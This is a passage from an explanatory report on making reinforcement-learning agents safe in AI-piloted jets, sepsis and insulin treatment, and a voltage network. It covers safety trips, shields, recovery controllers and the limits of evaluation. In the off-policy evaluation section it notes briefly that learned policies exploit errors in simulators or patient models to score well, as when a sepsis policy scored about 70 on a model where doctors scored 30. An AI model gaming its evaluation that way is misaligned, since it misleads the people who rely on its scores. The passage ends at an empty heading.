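The first live flights came in December 2022. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives the example of an agent that approached its opponent too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. Pilots suggested tying the closing speed to the distance, and the engineers built that rule into the training. The company says this improved both precision and safety. Shield AI has a commercial interest in presenting the tests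 as a success, so its admission that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one" is more credible.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, although Kohler's wording could mean that the 21 flights include the dogfights.

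In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots aboard never had to take over during the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video for the claim that the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight. Officials kept the win rate secret.

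This is good evidence that a team can train agents in simulation, find their faults in flight and correct them without hurting anyone. It is much weaker evidence about the failure rate of any one policy, because the engineers kept changing the software and the 21 flights did not all test the same agent. A company that counted every flight as evidence for its final version would overstate how much that version had been tested.

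### What the safety arrangement required

The agents flew with a safety system that engineers had proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged when they installed the AI. According to The Air Current, the system's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every flight was "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

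The trips were part of a larger arrangement. Aerospace America reports that two pilots were aboard every flight and that four years of simulator and solo flight tests came before the dogfights. Shield AI ran its agents in high-fidelity simulation and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground before any flight. Its rules for breaking off an engagement included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Prince adds in *The AI Test Force* that the school's main concern was whether the agents followed human pilots' rules, which it checked in simulation and again in the air.

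No full price is public, but a longer version of Kohler's announcement quotes an official on "multi-million dollar investments" in the aircraft, a digital test environment and further test flights. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists what the laboratory had to develop, including simulation environments, virtual aircraft, small flying models and the software connections to the full-size jet.

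The spending also saved time. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that one team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. DARPA skipped a planned stage with small aircraft and estimates that this saved a year or more. Because the trips did not depend on the agent, an error in the simulator could spoil a test without causing the loss of an aircraft, so the team could risk discovering such errors in flight.

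However, the absence of pilot takeovers is less informative than it sounds, because a safety trip disconnects the agent without waiting for a pilot's decision, and Kohler does not report how many trips occurred.

A trip also works only if the system can still recover after the agent is cut off. At 10,000 feet, a jet has room to recover. On the voltage network, the old controller would take over, but it could do no better at noon if the agent had already filled the batteries. The company would have to set the trip to act on battery charge during the morning, hours before any voltage left the legal band. Such early limits would sometimes stop an agent that would have done nothing wrong. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which describes flights of a gentler limiter on the same aircraft with a human pilot, warns that conventional trips can be too restrictive.

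### Later flights on the X-62A

In 2025 the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and students at the school tested domain randomization on the aircraft in a missile-evasion project. According to Aerospace America, dozens of agents started in simplified, randomized simulations, and the best moved on to more realistic ones. At least five reached the final stage of about half a dozen flights against simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points in those flights, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

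The agents mostly flew as expected, but one banked right and pushed the nose down in order to go left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been good, since nothing in the simulation required an agent to fly like a human. But it would make a safety pilot's job harder, because a pilot who can't tell an unusual manoeuvre from a fault may take over too early or too late.

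These flights also did not test the whole gap between simulation and reality. The aircraft was real, but the missiles were not, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in April 2026 tests, an agent relying on a real infrared sensor intercepted a live jet 27 times in eight flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that the test flights still carry a human safety pilot, more than three years after the first AI flights.

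### Learning from past records

Nobody has a simulator of a human patient as good as an F-16 simulator. Hospitals do have records of what doctors did and what happened next, and an agent can learn from those without treating anyone. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. Each entry contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. From these, a typical algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking a in s:

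Q(s, a) = average of [r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′]

The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q.

An agent on a live system that overestimates an action will try it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An agent that learns only from past records cannot test the action, so the error remains. Choosing the action with the highest estimate also favours overestimated actions, just as choosing the policy that does best in a simulator favours policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, warn that learning from records can perform poorly in situations that are rare or absent in the data.

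Using past records costs less than running experiments, but preparing them still costs money. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) found more than 10,000 different text labels for prescriptions of a single drug in one hospital database. They excluded many hospitals, some because the records did not show how fast the infusion pumps were running.

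### Why the sickest patients got the least treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about when to start them and how much to give. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an agent trained on intensive-care records. It sorted patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended a dose of each treatment. Its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

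*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied a standard algorithm to much the same problem, using records of 19,275 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote the paper. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, which makes little clinical sense.

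For example, suppose 1,000 patients are in the same very severe state. Doctors treat 990, of whom 40 per cent die, and leave 10 untreated, of whom two die. The algorithm estimates a death rate of 40 per cent with treatment and 20 per cent without, so it recommends no treatment.

The ten may have survived by luck. If the true death rate without treatment were 60 per cent, the chance of two or fewer deaths among ten patients would be about 1.2 per cent. But if each of 750 states had a similar group of ten, about nine of the groups would show such a result. The ten may also have been less ill than their measurements suggested, and the doctors may have left them untreated for that reason. A factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder, and more records of the same kind do not remove it.

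A missing confounder can also push a policy towards too much treatment. The agent built by Nanayakkara and colleagues consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas doctors had given them only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The records included patients who went without a drug and died, but did not show when a family, after talking to the doctor, had decided to stop extraordinary measures. The agent therefore could not distinguish these patients from those whose doctors were still trying to prolong their lives.

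The designers' choices also affect what an agent learns. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation far more often than doctors did, because it identified patients who needed treatment and had no other treatment to choose. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. They also repeatedly grouped the patients into 100 states, using a different random starting point each time. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, although the data and the algorithm were the same.

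### Estimating a policy from other people's decisions

Before anyone uses such a policy, its developers want to know how patients would fare under it. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from the same kind of records. The basic method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

w = the product, over all decisions, of (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that the doctors take it)

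The estimate is the average of each patient's weight times their outcome. If the new policy recommends exactly one action in each situation, a single disagreement with the recorded treatment makes a patient's weight zero, so that patient's outcome doesn't affect the estimate.

Suppose the new policy agrees with the doctors half the time, independently at each of ten decisions. The share of records that match throughout is

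0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so about 10 of 10,000 patients count, each with a weight of 1,024. A single death among those ten changes the estimated death rate by about 10 percentage points. If the policy's true death rate were 20 per cent, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten died and the policy looked perfect.

| Agreement at each decision | Matching records after 10 decisions | Matching records after 20 decisions |
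|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 of 10,000 | Probably none |
| 80 per cent | 1,074 | 115 |
| 90 per cent | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 95 per cent | 5,987 | 3,585 |

In the sepsis data, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients were treated throughout as Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy recommended. Those patients also had unusually short stays, about 15 hours compared with an average of 52. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

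Refined versions of the method reduce the random error but introduce bias. One of them ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose records matched that policy were those the doctors had not needed to treat, most of whom were going to recover anyway.

Another approach builds a statistical model of patients from the records and tests the policy on it. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors scored about 30, and a score of 50 meant that nobody died. The learned policy scored about 70 on the model because the algorithm had exploited the model's errors, as the voltage agent would exploit errors in its simulator.

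To make evaluation easier, Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to consider only actions that doctors took often enough to judge, and policies that stay close to existing practice. In the table, raising the agreement from 50 to 90 per cent increases the number of usable records from 10 to almost 3,500. But the agent can then choose only among things doctors already do, so it will not discover a new treatment.

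### The reply to the AI Clinician's critics

Critics argued that the AI Clinician might recommend dangerous treatment, and that on most runs of their own test a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had limited the agent to decisions that doctors made fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. They also said that the no-drug result reflected the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician on average recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment.

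The restriction removes the most extreme recommendations, but it leaves 237 states in which at most one patient in 20 had received the recommended treatment. A sequence of individually reasonable actions can also be an untested plan. If doctors choose each of three actions 5 per cent of the time, independently, only one record in 8,000 contains all three in a row. The average dose also gives no assurance about the treatment of the sickest patients, because they are a small part of the total.

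Komorowski and colleagues also tested their model by generating 2.5 million imaginary patient histories. The model predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, very close to the 22.5 per cent in the data. But the imaginary patients received the treatments that doctors usually give, so the test, like replaying last year's voltages, does not check what would happen under the new policy.

The two sides were closer on readiness than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing, on new patients, before any clinical use.

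In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained 81 models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change. Including the doctors' treatments in the input data hardly improved the predictions. If the effects of different doses are too small to detect in the records, an agent can learn little from them, however good its algorithm. Park and colleagues allow that a better model might have found an effect. They consider it an open question whether policies learned from such public records can improve on current care, partly because ethical concerns make the policies hard to test on patients.

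### Records from a voltage controller

The voltage company's rule-based controller always does the same thing in the same situation, so even ten years of its logs contain no evidence about what would happen if an agent chose differently. The hospital records do not have this problem, because doctors disagree and give similar patients different treatments.

The company could collect the missing evidence by having the current controller vary its settings slightly, within limits the engineers consider safe, and logging the probability of each choice. This is still exploration on the live network, but it is much milder than letting an untrained agent experiment.

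Even then, long episodes make evaluation difficult. With 288 decisions a day, a policy that agreed with the controller 99 per cent of the time would match it throughout on only about 20 days a year. The company observes the voltage every five minutes, so it can use stretches shorter than a day, but they must still cover several hours because filling a battery in the morning affects the voltage at noon. Over a three-hour stretch of 36 decisions, a policy that agreed 90 per cent of the time would match the controller throughout in only about 2 per cent of the records. Off-policy evaluation could probably help with small adjustments to capacitor settings, but much less with a new way of managing the batteries.

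### From records to 16 patients

An insulin project in Shanghai combined both methods, then tested the result in stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a model that predicts how blood glucose responds to insulin. Their agent, RL-DITR, learned by treating this simulated patient. Training also rewarded it for staying close to doctors' doses, which limited how far it could exploit the model's errors.

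On patients from the same records, the predicted glucose levels were off by an average of 2.13 millimoles per litre, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0. A doctor who relied on such a prediction alone could easily mistake a patient heading below the range for one staying inside it.

The team next compared the agent's doses with those of 15 doctors on 40 past cases. The agent's doses differed from an expert panel's reference doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. In a blinded comparison on cases from another hospital, experts preferred the agent's plan to the treating doctor's about 65 per cent of the time. The team then installed the system in a hospital, where specialists judged its recommendations for 20 current patients at the bedside.

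It was only after this that 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the agent. Between the first and last day, their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and the time they spent in the target range rose from 61 to 86 per cent. The time they spent below the range hardly changed, going from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose that requires treatment.

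A trial with sixteen patients is enough to show that doctors could use the system on a ward and that it did not cause frequent, obvious harm. But the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the agent improved care. The patients were admitted to get their glucose under control, and many would probably have improved under ordinary treatment.

The trial is also too small to rule out a serious risk. If the treatment caused severe hypoglycaemia in one patient in 20, there would be a 44 per cent chance that none of the 16 patients had it. The patients also ate hospital meals and had no acute illness, so the result may not hold for people who skip meals at home or are acutely ill.

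Doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the agent's recommendations, so the good result came from the agent and the doctors together. Any dangerous recommendations may have been among the 9.8 per cent that the doctors rejected. A hospital that later removed the doctor's approval to save time would be using a system that the trial had not tested.

Larger and longer studies of learning-based insulin controllers remain scarce. In their September 2026 review, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues conclude that these controllers still need safety validation and long-term clinical evidence beyond short feasibility studies.

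The voltage company could copy most of these stages, but human approval would be harder. A doctor reviews a handful of insulin doses a day, while an engineer would have to approve 288 settings a day, with less than five minutes for each. Over two weeks, that would add up to 4,032 approvals, made day and night.

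## What a safety guarantee costs and what it covers

An engineer could not keep approving 288 voltage settings a day, but software can check every one. Other methods change the training so that the agent proposes fewer dangerous settings. Papers call both kinds of method "safe", but some methods have no proof of safety, and every proof depends on an assumption that the company would have to check on its own network.

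### Penalty weights that change during training

The Lagrangian method, described in the opening section, is the cheapest to add to an existing algorithm. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ by a multiple of the gap between the average cost C and the limit d:

new λ = λ + η × (C − d), or zero if that is negative

The step size η sets how fast the weight moves.

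In the voltage example, leaving the batteries idle during an interval could cause a violation but save 12 points of wear. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.01, the limit is one violation a day, and the agent begins with 51 a day. λ then rises by 0.5 a day and reaches 12 after 24 days, when the penalty for a violation equals the wear it saves. By then the agent has caused 1,224 violations, at a cost of $12.2 million.

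The violations also come back. When the weight λ is just above 12, the agent causes none, and λ falls by 0.01 a day. Once λ drops below 12, the agent causes 51 violations in a day, which raises λ by 0.5 and prevents violations for about another 50 days. The agent still meets its limit because it averages one violation a day. A real agent would respond more gradually, but the swings that Ji and colleagues saw in PPO-Lagrangian's costs probably have the same cause.

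Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) write in *PROSH* that Lagrangian methods can balance cost and reward well, given enough iterations and tuning, but do not guarantee safety.

The finished policy can exceed its safety limit by a wide margin. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. PPO-Lagrangian ended at 0.001 on an easy running task, but at 0.326 on a four-legged "ant" and 0.377 on a model of the Go1, a commercial robot dog. CPO ended at 0.956 on the Go1, and over all of training it fell more than twice as often as PPO with no limit. Daneshmand and colleagues say poor tuning does not explain these results, but they did not tune either algorithm for the tasks, so better settings might have helped.

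A company with plenty of past records can train an agent towards an average limit without causing live violations. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) discard every recorded episode that exceeded the limit and train a policy on the rest. Their policies met the limit on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks. A company would still need to find out whether its own task resembled the three on which the policies exceeded the limit.

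### One voltage decision through a shield

A shield that predicted only the next voltage would not have prevented the unlawful voltages on those ten afternoons, because charging the batteries in the morning lowers the voltage at that moment. The shield also has to calculate whether the company could still keep the voltage lawful for the rest of the day.

Suppose the voltage at the far end of a street is 249 volts at 11:10 on a clear May morning. From noon until three, solar power will raise it to 256 volts unless the battery absorbs power. In the shield's model of the network, every 10 kilowatts absorbed lowers the voltage by 1 volt. To keep the voltage at 253, the battery must therefore absorb 30 kilowatts for three hours, which requires 90 kilowatt-hours of free capacity. The battery has 92 of its 200 kilowatt-hours free.

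1. The agent proposes charging at 60 kilowatts for five minutes, which would reduce the energy lost in the wires and use 5 kilowatt-hours of space.
2. The shield predicts 243 volts for the next interval, which is lawful.
3. The shield then simulates the afternoon with the old controller in charge. The battery starts with 87 kilowatt-hours free and is full after 2 hours 54 minutes, so the street spends the last six minutes at 256 volts.
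4. The shield rejects the proposal and applies the old controller's setting, which leaves the battery idle. The voltage stays at 249 and the 92 kilowatt-hours stay free.

Every setting that passes this check leaves the network in a state from which the old controller can finish the day lawfully, so the shield can always fall back on the old controller at the next decision. If the model is right, this guarantee holds at every step, however badly the agent behaves. At a hundredth of a second per simulated decision, looking ahead to three o'clock takes less than half a second.

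Suppose the cable has 10 per cent more resistance than the model assumes. The sun then raises the voltage at the far end by 17.6 volts instead of 16, to 257.6, and every 10 kilowatts the battery absorbs lowers it by 1.1 volts. To hold the voltage at 253, the battery has to absorb about 42 kilowatts, or 125 kilowatt-hours over the three hours. If it has 92 kilowatt-hours free at noon, it is full by about 2:12, and the street is over the limit for the remaining 48 minutes. The shield worked as designed, but the company still has about ten violations, which cost it $100,000.

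The engineers can protect against this error by reserving more of the battery. If they design for a resistance up to 20 per cent above their estimate, the shield has to keep 155 kilowatt-hours free at noon instead of 90. On sunny mornings the agent can then use only 45 of the battery's 200 kilowatt-hours, compared with 110 before. To get this guarantee, the company gives up part of the savings the agent was supposed to produce.

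### Shields that work with probabilities

The example treated the weather as certain. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for uncertain conditions. The method trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to make a violation as unlikely as possible. When the first policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy acts from then on. If the probability is below the allowance for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses what the agent does.

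The allowances for the steps in an episode must add up to no more than ε. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the chance of a violation in the whole episode is then at most ε, provided the backup policy could meet this limit from the start. If the voltage company accepted a 1 per cent chance of a violation each day and divided it equally among the day's 288 decisions, each would have an allowance of 0.0035 per cent. An equal division is usually too cautious, because it gives decisions on a quiet night the same allowance as those at a sunny noon. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest deducting only the immediate risk taken at each step and carrying the rest forward.

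The proof's practical value depends on where the probabilities come from. If engineers know them exactly, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. In four small simulated tasks of this kind, the measured probability of a safe episode was at least 0.997 on three. On the fourth, a media-streaming task, it was 0.951 against a target of 0.96, a gap the paper attributes to measurement error. If the shield has to estimate the probabilities from experience, the guarantee begins only after it has enough data. A third version learns the risk of each action directly, and its guarantee applies only once that learning has converged, so it does not protect customers during the first weeks on a live network.

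ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, puts a shield around an average limit. The agent has a budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur, and it proposes a set of probabilities instead of one action. A neural network estimates the lowest future cost possible after each action. If the proposal would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest action until it fits. With a budget of 0.5 violations, a proposal that would cost 0.8 and a safest action that would cost 0.2, the safest action gets a probability of

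(0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

The agent then takes the risky option half the time. A limit on the average permits this, but 256 volts still breaches the voltage regulations, even if the network company might have chosen differently.

The guarantee also loosens with the error of the learned estimate:

expected cost ≤ d + 2Δ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here Δ is the largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is set so that 1 ÷ (1 − γ) equals the day's 288 decisions, an error of only 0.01 violations adds 5.76 violations to a limit of one a day. Another version of the bound in the same paper would add about half as much, still almost three violations a day. Testing cannot measure Δ directly, because the largest error may be in a situation that the test never reached. The error is also likely to be large early in training, and the paper does not develop a safety margin that adjusts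 to it, leaving that for future work.

ProSh did much better in practice than the formula might suggest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran it three times on each of six simulated tasks. It stayed under the cost limit throughout on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks about driving in circles. On the remaining two, where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, its average cost was close to or below the limit, but some runs went over. It also earned less reward there than CPO, which exceeded the limit. The proof that ProSh can find the best policy within the limit applies only to environments with no randomness, which excludes a network that depends on the weather.

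### Recovery controllers

A recovery controller, like those in the cooling plants and on Yang and colleagues' walking robot, acts later than a shield. It takes over only after the system leaves a region that engineers consider safe.

Daneshmand and colleagues define the region by the height and tilt of a robot's body and enlarge it as training goes on. Their method, SafeExplorer, leaves the recovery controller's actions out of the calculation that improves the policy, so the agent is not trained as if it had chosen them. It also trains the agent to imitate those actions, but only from successful rescues. When the team kept the recovery controller's actions in the calculation and left out SafeExplorer's other changes, the robots fell between 3.4 and 11 times as often as with the full method.

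The paper's central theorem is that the calculated improvements point, on average, in the right direction for the agent and recovery controller working together. The theorem sets no limit on falls, and Daneshmand and colleagues claim only to reduce them. The reductions in simulation were large, but someone must first train the recovery controller, which also falls during training.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery controller | Reduction without and with those falls |
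|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times; 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times; 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times; 2.8 times |

Projects that share one recovery controller also share the falls that occur while training it. Over 40 training runs, this raises the reduction in the Ant's falls from 2 times to 29 times. The voltage company benefits even more because it already owns a working controller and has no failures from training one.

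A bad recovery controller is worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues varied only the controller on a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D. They graded each controller beforehand on 200 situations in which the robot would almost always fall without help.

| Share of falls prevented in the advance test | Falls in 8 million training steps | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 9,634 | 636 |
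| No recovery controller | 37,954 | 848 |
| 72 per cent | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58 per cent | 115,608 | 30 |

The robot fell about three times as often with a controller that saved it 72 per cent of the time as it did with no controller, about once every 67 steps compared with once every 210. The controller took over whenever the robot left a small region around its upright position, so it acted very often. It also prevented the agent from learning to walk, as the reward of 29 shows.

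Even the best controller in the table reduced the reward by a quarter, and the agent came to depend on it. When the controller was switched off after training, the reward fell from 636 to 260. A regulator would therefore have to approve the agent and its recovery controller together, and the company could not later remove the controller to save money.

The voltage company could run the same advance test before training anything. It would simulate several hundred situations in which the agent is about to break the limit, hand each one to the old controller, and count how often the controller prevents the violation. If the count were low because the batteries were already full, the company would have to make the controller take over earlier in the morning.

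### Conventional limits on an insulin agent

Two recent insulin projects use conventional rules to limit the agent's doses. Both used only simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body produces little or no insulin. The target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), equivalent to the 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre in the Shanghai project.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, multiply each dose the agent chooses by

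(current glucose ÷ 112.5) × (current glucose ÷ previous glucose)²

The researchers set the ideal glucose level at 112.5 mg/dL. If glucose has fallen from 110 to 100, a factor of about 0.73 cuts the agent's chosen insulin dose by 27 per cent. At night a further factor cuts the dose by 20 or 40 per cent, and below 80 mg/dL the insulin stops. Over ten simulated days for each of 30 patients, the median patient spent 87.45 per cent of the time in the target range, and no patient had severely low glucose.

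The rule needs no model of the patient, so it is easy to build and inspect. But it reacts only to glucose levels the sensor has already measured, and stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof that the controller makes correct decisions. Training took more than 4,000 simulated days per patient, or about 11 years, and would have included frequent treatment failures if the patients had been real.

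*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to act before glucose drops. At each decision, the system simulates 30 possible dose sequences over the next half hour, discards any that would take glucose too low, and gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, a rule much like Zhao's adjusts the dose. This is model predictive control, a standard engineering method, except that the system learns its model of the patient from the agent's own doses.

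The limiter therefore gives no protection at the start. It switches on only after the typical prediction error has fallen below 15 mg/dL, and an error of that size still matters close to the danger zone. Suppose the system predicts 60 mg/dL and counts anything below 54 as unsafe. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the true value will be below 54 about a third of the time. The paper also gives the threshold as 54 in some places and 70 in another. A company would have to resolve this discrepancy before it could claim to enforce any limit.

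The benefit for adults was small. With the limiter, they spent 72.51 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 69.97 per cent with the agent alone and 69.85 per cent with the standard treatment. They also spent more time below the range than under standard treatment (1.52 per cent compared with 0.86). In children, the system did worse than standard treatment. Huang and colleagues think the model failed to capture children's faster and larger glucose changes. A limiter that relies on a learned model can therefore work least well for the patients who most need it.

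The two projects' percentages are not a fair comparison of the two limiters, because the simulated meals, sensors and patient groups differed. Neither project proved a limit on low glucose. The voltage company could build a similar limiter by letting the agent move each setting only slightly from the old controller's choice. Engineers could then test the edges of that range in advance, but the agent could not discover a very different way to run the batteries.

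### The data price of allowing no violation

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much more data an algorithm needs if its final policy must meet an average limit exactly. Their algorithm learns from a simulator that it can start in any state. To find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible, it needs roughly the following number of simulated steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

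if the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε:  SA ÷ [(1 − γ)³ ε²]

if the policy must meet the limit:  SA ÷ [(1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²]

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Here ε is an error in reward or cost, whereas in RECREG it is a probability. The new quantity, ζ, is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. When ζ is small, few policies meet the limit, so the algorithm has to measure costs very precisely to identify them. The paper also proves that, in the hardest cases, no algorithm can do much better than the second formula.

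Dividing the second number by the first gives

1 ÷ [(1 − γ)² ζ²]

For the voltage agent, let 1 ÷ (1 − γ) again be 288 and the limit be one violation a day. If the safest possible policy averages 0.5 violations a day, ζ is 0.5 and the ratio is (288 ÷ 0.5)², or about 332,000. If it averages 0.9, ζ is 0.1 and the company needs 25 times as much data. These figures are for the hardest problems of a given size, and a real network's physical structure makes learning easier. But they suggest that a larger battery would increase ζ and so could reduce the data the company needs, as well as reducing the voltage.

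"Zero violation" in this literature usually means that the average meets its limit exactly, so the policy can still cause one violation a day. To forbid violations, the company would have to set the limit to zero. Even the safest policy cannot average less than zero, so ζ would also be zero, and the formula would no longer give a finite number. Under this theorem, no amount of data is enough for an every-step limit. The assurance has to come from another source, such as known physics or a mentor who can be asked for help.

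Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for a shield that has to learn its probabilities. Each action must be tried in each state roughly

(H ÷ ε′)² × S

times, again without constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, and ε′ must be smaller than the allowance per step. Suppose the voltage company describes its network with only 1,000 states, looks three hours ahead and accepts a 1 per cent chance of a violation each day. H is 36 and ε′ is at most 0.01 ÷ 288, which gives about 10¹⁵ trials of each action in each state. On the live network, that would take ten billion years for a single combination. In the simulator, at a hundredth of a second per decision, it would take 340,000 years.

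The formula also requires trials of the dangerous actions, so a company that followed it on a live network would cause the violations it was trying to prevent. In experiments on small simulated tasks, shields that learned from far less data than the formula requires reached their targets in almost all cases, and most of the shortfalls came on tasks with many states. The learned shield may therefore work long before its guarantee applies, but until then the company would have only test results to show a regulator.

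### Do guarantees for simplified models give false comfort?

Critics of safety guarantees can point out that a proof applies to a model of the network, not to the real network that serves customers. In the voltage example, the shield approved every setting on an afternoon with ten violations. A company that relied on the proof might also test less and so take longer to notice such violations.

Daneshmand and colleagues report a case of this kind in their own work, in which each part could pass its own test while the Walker2D robot kept falling. Their best recovery controller prevented 96 to 99 per cent of falls in the advance tests, but reduced falls by only 7 to 13 per cent in its first training runs. The fault was in the trigger, which measured distance from the upright position in a way that hardly registered a collapse in height. In those early runs, which also included a weaker controller,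 61 per cent of the falls came in episodes where the trigger never fired.

Defenders can reply that a guarantee reduces what has to be tested and shows where to focus the testing. The proof behind RECREG holds for any task policy, so a company could retrain its agent every month without proving the shield again. The X-62A's engineers likewise kept the same safety system when they installed new agents. Without a guarantee, every new neural network could behave in unknown ways, so the company has to test it in as many situations as it can afford.

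| Method | What it promises | What the company has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty | Nothing during training; afterwards, a tendency towards an average limit | The finished policy, in all conditions |
| ProSh | An average limit plus an allowance for error | The largest error of a neural network in any situation |
| Shield with a physical model | No violation at any step | Cables, batteries, sensors and the old controller |
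| RECREG with learned probabilities | A maximum chance of a violation per episode | The probabilities for every state and action |
| Recovery controller | No proved limit | Whether the trigger fires in time and how many rescues succeed |
| Insulin limiters | No proved limit | Sensor readings and, for Huang's system, prediction errors near the danger zone |

The defenders' reply is convincing for the physical model, because engineers can measure a cable's resistance and a battery's capacity and add a margin for what they cannot measure. It is much weaker for ProSh, because the guarantee depends on finding the largest error a neural network can make in any situation, which is about as hard as testing the agent itself.

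A wrong physical model also has the advantage that its errors are regular. If the cable has 10 per cent more resistance than the engineers assumed, the shield will underestimate how much the sun raises the voltage every morning. When it predicts a rise of 8 volts, the meter at the end of the street will show a rise of 8.8, hours before the voltage exceeds any limit. The company can log the difference at every decision and return control to the old controller when the difference exceeds the margin. It would then discover the faulty cable data on the first clear morning, without a violation.

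This check would miss faults that appear only under rare conditions. A battery that had lost capacity with age might behave normally until it was almost full, so its readings would agree with the model until the afternoon when the company needed the last 20 kilowatt-hours. Engineers would have to test for such faults, for example by filling each battery on a cloudy day when a mistake would do no harm.

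## Showing that a trained agent is safe by testing alone

A company that has no proof that its agent is safe, or doubts the proof's assumptions, can still freeze the policy, run it and count the failures. A short test is enough to expose an agent that fails often. An agent that has not failed yet is much harder to judge, because it may be very safe, or it may be mediocre and have avoided failure by chance.

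### How many clean trials are enough

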